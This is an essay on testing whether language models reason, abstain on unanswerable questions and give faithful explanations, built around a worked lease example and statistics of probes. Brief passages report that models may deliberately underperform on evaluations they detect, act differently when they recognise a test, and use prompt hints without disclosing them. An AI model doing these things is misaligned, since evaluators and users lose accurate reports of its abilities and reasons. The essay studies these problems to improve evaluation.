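|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The statistical objections are weak when the drops are this large. An average over 100 templates has a standard error of at most 5 points, and GPT-4o lost 32 points. The added length of the problems doesn't explain the result either. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did no worse when a problem had two more relevant clauses, but it lost 15 points when a problem had one irrelevant clause.

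The result also distinguishes between processes that can't be told apart by changing a problem's numbers. A pupil who has learned how to take 10% off a price also repeats learned steps, but is still reasoning if the problem calls for those steps. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has chosen a step because of the wording, as the surface-cue process predicts. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models often multiplied when they saw the word "discount", whatever the context.

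Some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One problem lists what Liam buys and asks how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The right total is $291, but o1-preview gave last year's total, $261.90. Another asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The price difference is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. People normally mention a condition because it matters, so a reader who works carefully from the text might also try to use it. That reader would be using a version of the fourth process in the table, plus the assumption that every detail has a purpose.

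One experiment counts against that explanation, at least for two small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have made it clear that some details have no purpose, but Llama 3 did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another experiment, the eight examples were solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Many models still failed, but some that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved considerably.

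The irrelevant-clause result is therefore the stronger part of the paper. It shows that the wording could lead even the best models of 2024 to take an unnecessary step. It doesn't show that they failed to reason in the remaining cases, and o1-preview still got more than three-quarters of the problems right. The result also doesn't show how later models would do.

### Puzzles without a solution

A 2025 dispute showed what can happen when a tester mistakes an unanswerable question for a hard one. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder by adding pieces. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond some level of difficulty, the accuracy of both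 fell to zero. Near that level, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

In one of the puzzles, several actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three actor-agent pairs and a three-person boat for more. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and that Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and scored every response to them as a failure.

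The criticism is decisive on that point. The impossible puzzles unintentionally tested how models handle unanswerable questions, and the scoring did not allow for abstention. Lawsen also says that models received zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but he quotes no response in which a model did so. A model that listed illegal crossings would also have received zero, and would have deserved to fail for giving a false answer, though not for poor planning. The error does not affect the smaller river crossings or the other three puzzles.

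#### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The rest of the dispute mostly concerns the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen argues that the models failed because the answers were so long. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13. Yet he acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, even though an answer for nine would need only about 5,000 tokens. He concludes that the models chose to stop early, and cites a model's response that includes a plan to stop to avoid making the answer too long.

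A simpler possibility is that the model works the same way on every puzzle and makes mistakes at a small, constant rate, which would look like a sudden collapse. If it gets 1% of moves wrong and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That is 53% with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. But this wouldn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the harder puzzles.

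Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but gives no figures, and says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have recalled the program. Changing a rule would make a better test. For example, if disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, moving a stack of n disks from one end to the other takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves, and the standard program makes illegal moves.

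The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Shojaee and colleagues report that the models did not benefit from being given an explicit algorithm. This would be expected if the models already knew the method but had trouble carrying it out, which is also how Lawsen interprets his own result. It remains disputed whether carrying out hundreds of steps without an error is part of reasoning. A tester who wants to know whether a model understands a problem can reasonably leave this ability out, but someone who needs the complete list of moves has to include it.

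### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model's answers alone are often not enough to identify the process that produced them, so a tester may want to look at the reasons the model gives. Sensitivity tests can check those reasons if the tester also records whether the new explanation mentions the edit.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* tested whether GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the factors that changed their decisions when they explained them. The models had to decide whether to inspect a safety report before launching a product. Removing the cost of inspecting changed 91–100% of the selected decisions, and nearly all the explanations mentioned the cost. A change of presentation reversed 48–80% of decisions, but only 20–68% of the explanations mentioned it. When the stated probability of a problem was increased to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned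 the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

Mentioning a factor that doesn't change the decision isn't necessarily misleading, because a model could consider it and find it too small to matter. Here the payoffs allow a rough check. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure cost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. Suppose every problem leads to a failure unless an inspection finds it, in which case the model cancels the launch. If p is the probability of a problem and c is the cost of inspecting, the gain from inspecting is

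[100(1 − p) − c] − [100(1 − p) − 150p] = 150p − c.

At a probability of 10%, an inspection is worth 15 points before subtracting its cost, so it makes sense to skip one that costs 30 or 60. At 70%, it is worth 105 points, more than any of the stated costs. In most explanations, Sonnet claimed to weigh expected gains and losses, which on these assumptions should have led it to inspect far more often. However, minor problems might not cause a failure, which would lower the value of inspecting and make some of its refusals reasonable.

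A change from 10% to 70% is also simple to describe, but a change in how a prompt presents a report is not. The edit to the presentation also had to reword the statements about probability and severity, so it changed more than the presentation.

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had models choose and explain moves in 200 chess endgame puzzles and removed every direct mention of the move from the explanations. Another model then tried to work out the move from the position and the remaining explanation. An explanation that contained the real reasons for the move should have helped the second model find it.

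On 50 of the puzzles, with explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, it hardly did.

| Material given to the second model | Llama 3.3 70B found the chosen move | Qwen3 32B found the chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, move removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The improvement from the first row to the second was small enough to be due to chance. But these second models were poor at chess and often failed to produce a readable move, so they might not have been able to use even a good explanation. Removing the move can also remove much of the reason for it, since chess players explain moves by naming pieces and squares. When GPT-4.1-mini itself was the second model, it recovered 38–40% of the chosen moves on the full set of puzzles, but a model that tends to prefer the same move in the same position could do that without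 the explanation. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the correct solution in only 6–9% of cases.

Parfenova also gave another Qwen model explanations that belonged to different puzzles. With the short explanations, the correct move was among the model's top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42%. The mismatched text affected the model's answers, much as the irrelevant clause did in the kiwi problem.

A reasoning model's written steps may also leave out what influenced its answer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that models can use a hint in the prompt without disclosing it. A tenant who reads "Clause 7 sets the notice period" in a model's reasoning knows where to look in the lease, but not whether clause 7 caused the answer. Changing the clause and asking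 again is a better way to find out.

### The captain's age and Moses' ark

The strongest reply to sceptics is that people fail the same tests. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked primary-school children questions such as how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Many combined the numbers and gave an age. Adults make similar mistakes. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson reported that people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

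In both cases, people had an ability that the situation didn't bring out. The children could reason, but they had spent years on school problems that always had an answer, so adding the animals was a sensible guess about what the teacher wanted. The adults knew the story and understood the question well enough to answer it, but they didn't check every word. A model that gives a deposit for a lease without one, or subtracts five small kiwis, could be in the same position. Training on questions that nearly always have answers makes this more plausible.

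The reply has limits, because people fail some of these tests less often than models do. Tsvilodub and colleagues' volunteers abstained more reliably than the reasoning models, though their instructions were somewhat easier. Gardner and his co-authors took their own edited tests, and on some of them they lost far less accuracy than the models did. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people on the kiwi problems. They say that changing the names wouldn't confuse a grade-school pupil who understood the mathematics, but pupils' answers to the captain problem suggest that they may be less reliable than that.

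The argument that a single failure doesn't settle whether a model has an ability also applies to a single correct answer.

The Moses case is persuasive because people give the right name when asked directly who built the ark. If a model answered that the landlord maintains the garage, the tenant can run the same check by starting a new conversation with the same lease and asking, "Does the lease mention a garage?" If the model correctly answers no, it can find the relevant fact but failed to use it the first time, much as people do with Moses. If it answers yes, there is more reason to doubt that it can check the lease at all.

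## From test results to trust in an answer

A follow-up question about the garage can help explain one mistake, but the tenant still has to decide whether to act on "60 days". Reading the notice clause is the quickest check, so nobody would run hundreds of prompts for one two-page lease. A tenants' advice service that answers such questions every day might run that many, and it could use this lease as its test document.

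### A full test session on the lease

The service writes 20 gap questions about things the lease could easily have covered but doesn't, such as the deposit. One is "If I give notice today, when can I leave?", which can't be answered without today's date. Each gap question has an answerable control with the missing fact added. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025) recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

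The service also writes ten wordings of the notice question and makes ten copies of the lease with one fact changed in each. It runs every prompt five times, each in a new conversation, for 300 runs in total. It decides in advance which answers count as right.

The test record includes the exact model version, the date, the settings, the full instructions, the text of each lease and every response. These details are hard to recover later. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course without logging the exact model versions. Even a careful record may show only what the tester requested. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment by Bahuguna in which a provider accepted a setting for switching a model's reasoning on or off but ignored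 it.

The results below are invented.

| Part of the session | Prompts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap questions | 20 questions, 5 runs each | 100 abstentions out of 100 |
| Answerable controls | The same 20 with the missing fact added, 5 runs each | 94 right, 4 wrong, 2 false abstentions |
| Reworded question | 10 wordings, 5 runs each | "60 days" 50 times out of 50 |
| Edited facts | 10 edits, 5 runs each | New value 46 times, old value 4 times |

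The reworded questions give the service good reason to think that the answer "60 days" does not depend on how the tenant asks. The edits are evidence that the answer comes from the lease, because four of them changed the notice period and the model gave the new number in all 20 runs.

All four old values came from one edit, which changed the start date from 1 March to 1 April. The service rereads that copy and finds that a later clause still has the first rent payment due on 1 March. The edited lease is inconsistent, so the service has to correct it and rerun the test before attributing the old values to the model.

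The gap questions and controls together show that the model can tell a missing fact from a stated one, at least on this lease and with these instructions. Its paired shift is 98 points. Both false abstentions came from the copy that called the deposit a "security payment", so the service should try more leases with unusual terms. The four wrong answers came from the question about leaving, after the service had added that today was 10 June. Sixty days later is 9 August, but the model answered 10 August, perhaps because it counted two calendar months.

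### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a good system notices 90% of gaps and a poor one notices 60%. If the probes are independent, ten passes out of ten favour the good system by

(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

If the service initially put the odds at 9 to 1 against having the good system, the odds would now be about 6 to 1 in favour. One failure among the ten would reduce the ratio from 58 to about 10.

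Easy probes are worth much less. If the good system notices 99% of them and the poor one 95%, ten passes favour the good system by only

(0.99 / 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 to 1.

The odds would still be about 6 to 1 against it. A probe is informative only if a poor system would often fail it.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the same argument about tests that try to provoke harmful output. If a test prompt provokes harmful output from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single prompt that provokes none shifts the odds ninefold towards the system being acceptable. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output.

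These ratios compare two particular systems. To put a limit on the error rate itself, let e be the share of gaps that the model misses. The chance of n clean probes in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. After 20 clean probes, the model could still miss up to about 15% of similar gaps, at the usual 95% confidence level. The exact limit is 13.9%, as the approximation works best for samples above 30. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean probes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for medical trials with no recorded side effects, also considers how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Thorough checking matters here too, because a model judge that mistakes false answers for abstentions can also produce a perfect score.

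The service can't use its 100 clean runs to claim a limit of 3%, because they cover only 20 questions and five runs of one question are not independent. *KinyaMed* (2026) has a similar problem with test items generated from a small stock of phrases, and treats the effective number of items as closer to the number of phrases. If the service's 20 questions covered only four gaps, with five wordings each, the exact limit could be as high as 53%.

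Even much larger tests can be inconclusive. On *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%. The 95% interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result can't show whether the model meets the 95% pass mark. At the same score, a test would need about 350 questions to show that the model falls short. The score was also the highest of 28, and the highest score in a large group is more likely than the others to be partly due to luck.

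### What a noticed gap leaves unchecked

In the invented session, the model detected every time that today's date was missing, but usually got the answer wrong once it had the date. Detecting missing information and calculating correctly are different abilities. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a similar split in mechanics. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) examines the opposite case, counting a model's failures on trap versions of problems it can otherwise solve.

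A model can also misread a clause, for example by reporting the landlord's notice period as the tenant's. Changing only the tenant's period would expose this error, because the answer would stay the same.

An omission is harder to catch. Suppose the notice clause also requires notice to end on the last day of a month. A tenant who gives notice on 10 June then has to pay rent until 31 August, so "60 days" is true but incomplete. The model could leave out this condition and still pass every test by repeating "60 days" for every rewording, giving the new number after every edit, and abstaining when the whole clause is removed.

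To catch such errors, the tenant has to read the full clause, look for other mentions of notice in the lease and count the days again. A reference to "clause 7" makes these checks easier but doesn't replace them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, but citations could also increase their trust in answers that the cited source only weakly supported.

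### Agreement between repeated answers

The model gave "60 days" in all 50 runs with reworded questions. This agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) presents a well-known way to measure such agreement.

They ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The simpler version of their measure, *semantic entropy*, is the entropy of the shares of answers in each group. It is calculated like the sensitivity score for rewordings, but isn't scaled from 0 to 1. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same and rises as they spread over more meanings. The grouping can go wrong, for example when one answer gives an exact date and another gives only the year.

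Farquhar and colleagues tested how well the measure predicted mistakes on five sets of questions, using models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. This probability, called the AUROC, would be 50% for guessing, and it was 69% when answers were not grouped by meaning. The models answered without a source document, so these figures may not apply to questions about a lease.

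#### Errors that repeat

The method looks for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception in training.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores partly follow from the definition, since errors that never vary have an entropy of about zero. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Checking for agreement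 could therefore miss a larger share of their errors as models grow.

Newer models make such errors too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports on nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet. Three further answers all supported the mistake in four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Claude Sonnet errors. A model's stated confidence can also change with the wording of the question. In the same study, equivalent wordings of the confidence question moved 4.0–9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

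In Ding's data, which has 50 answers per question, agreement among answers always correlated with correctness, but not strongly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The correlation was weakest for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the hard multiple-choice science test. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Across all cases, the majority answer was wrong 52% of the time, so an error was only slightly less likely when agreement was high.

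#### Reasoning and repeated errors

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike by switching it on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose that, of six wrong answers to the notice question, four are "30 days" and two are "90 days". The chance that two picked at random match is (12 + 2)/30, or about 47%. With reasoning switched on, the average chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model and from 30% to 49% in the larger one.

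Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model may therefore deserve more trust overall, even though repeating the question is less likely to expose its remaining errors.

#### Different versions and different models

Changing the form of a question can reveal more than repeating it exactly. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) charted the same data in eight styles and asked three image-reading models about each version. Agreement across the eight versions predicted correctness better than agreement across eight answers to one version. The models were small and dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the charts were artificial, but the result supports rewording the tenant's question instead of asking it five times.

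They also worked out when agreement can rule out a wrong majority answer. If no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of the wrong answers, none can make up more than 1/L of all the answers, so an answer whose true share is above 1/L must be right. With L = 2, a share above 50% is enough. With L = 1, a single misreading can account for every error, and even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. When the majority was wrong in their tests, L was typically between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67–75%. Nobody can calculate L for a new question without knowing the right answer.

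A second model can help check an answer if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1-70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. But Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Agreement between two models is useful evidence, but the answer still needs to be checked against the lease.

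### From the test to everyday use

Kaur points out that a large enough sample is only one condition for trusting a test. The test inputs also have to resemble those in real use, and the model has to do well on items outside the test as well.

The service ran each probe in a new conversation, but a real tenant might ask about the deposit after the model has already said "$1,400". *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested the effect of such earlier statements. When the evidence was neutral, a confident claim in the model's previous turn lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points in Gemma and 6.7 in gpt-oss. A user who insisted on the claim instead raised abstention in some models, by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 in Qwen3.5. The insistent message also asked for confirmation, and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention, so user pressure may not explain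 the whole rise. Still, a score from new conversations may not apply to long ones. The service can reduce this problem by taking its probes from questions that tenants have asked and including the surrounding conversation.

A model may also have learned published probes in training. *Execution-grounded evaluation* checked for this by changing the numbers in 346 problems and comparing the accuracy of 16 models on both versions. Another check identified 12 leaked problems. Leaving out all 32 suspicious problems only reduced the largest difference between versions from 2.3 to 2.2 points. Leaks therefore seem to have had little effect on those scores, although the comparison could have missed an advantage of less than about two points. Unanswerable questions could be more vulnerable, since a model only has to learn to abstain when it recognizes the question. The service should keep its questions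 private and replace some regularly.

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and a model could also be more careful than usual. If the whole session triggers the same change in behaviour, adding more probes of the same kind won't correct the result. A tenant wouldn't send twenty questions about missing clauses, so the service should mix them with ordinary questions. It should also check a sample of answers from real use against the leases.

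Finally, earlier results can go out of date if a provider changes the model behind a service without changing its name, or if the service's own staff edit the instructions. After finding that the course data lacked version numbers, Ding repeated part of the study on 48 questions with two fixed, recorded model versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than a smaller model's, but no more accurate.

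The advice service can rerun its 20 gap questions every month, but this will catch only large changes. If an update made the model miss 10% of gaps, it would still pass all 20 questions about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

### What users make of "I don't know"

A user who sees a model decline a question might think it is careful and trust its other answers more. That trust is reasonable if the model declines mainly when it is likely to be wrong, but risky if its other answers are no better than before. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested whether refusals increase trust in this way. In their experiment, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 general questions with prewritten responses. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, and half of the remaining answers were false.

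Refusals did not make the other answers seem more accurate or help people tell true answers from false ones. On a five-point scale, people rated true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones, and this difference was similar in every group. People were right not to give higher ratings when the system sometimes refused, because half of its definite answers were false either way. If a real system declined the questions it was likely to get wrong, its other answers would be more accurate, and users who reacted in the same way would underrate them.

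People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were rare, but made no clear difference when they were more frequent. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could reward a model for guessing.

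By contrast, average trust was higher when only the doubtful parts of an answer were removed. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. One group saw the original text, one saw the errors highlighted, one saw the text with the errors removed, and one saw them replaced by vague statements. Trust averaged 3.22 out of 5 for the original and 3.87 for both the removed and vague versions. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They were right 86% of the time after removal and 90% with vague replacements, compared with 66% after highlighting and 78% with the original. Only the differences from the highlighted version were statistically clear.

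The higher trust was justified because people had identified the errors beforehand and the corrected biographies contained none. A real system would miss some of its errors, and the same increase in trust could lead users to accept the ones it missed.

Both experiments used ratings or judgments with nothing real at stake, and people may act differently when a decision matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a task that comes closer to real reliance. Participants saw the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Half of the answers were wrong, and anyone who always relied on the system or always looked the answer up would score a total of zero. A similar task could test whether refusals make people better at choosing which of the other answers to check.

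There is better evidence that abstaining protects people from the false answer they would otherwise get. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) found in *Know What Not To Know* that a system's suggestions on ambiguous items could sway people's decisions, even towards wrong ones. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI persona answered 52% of the unanswerable questions people asked it, and people accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases.
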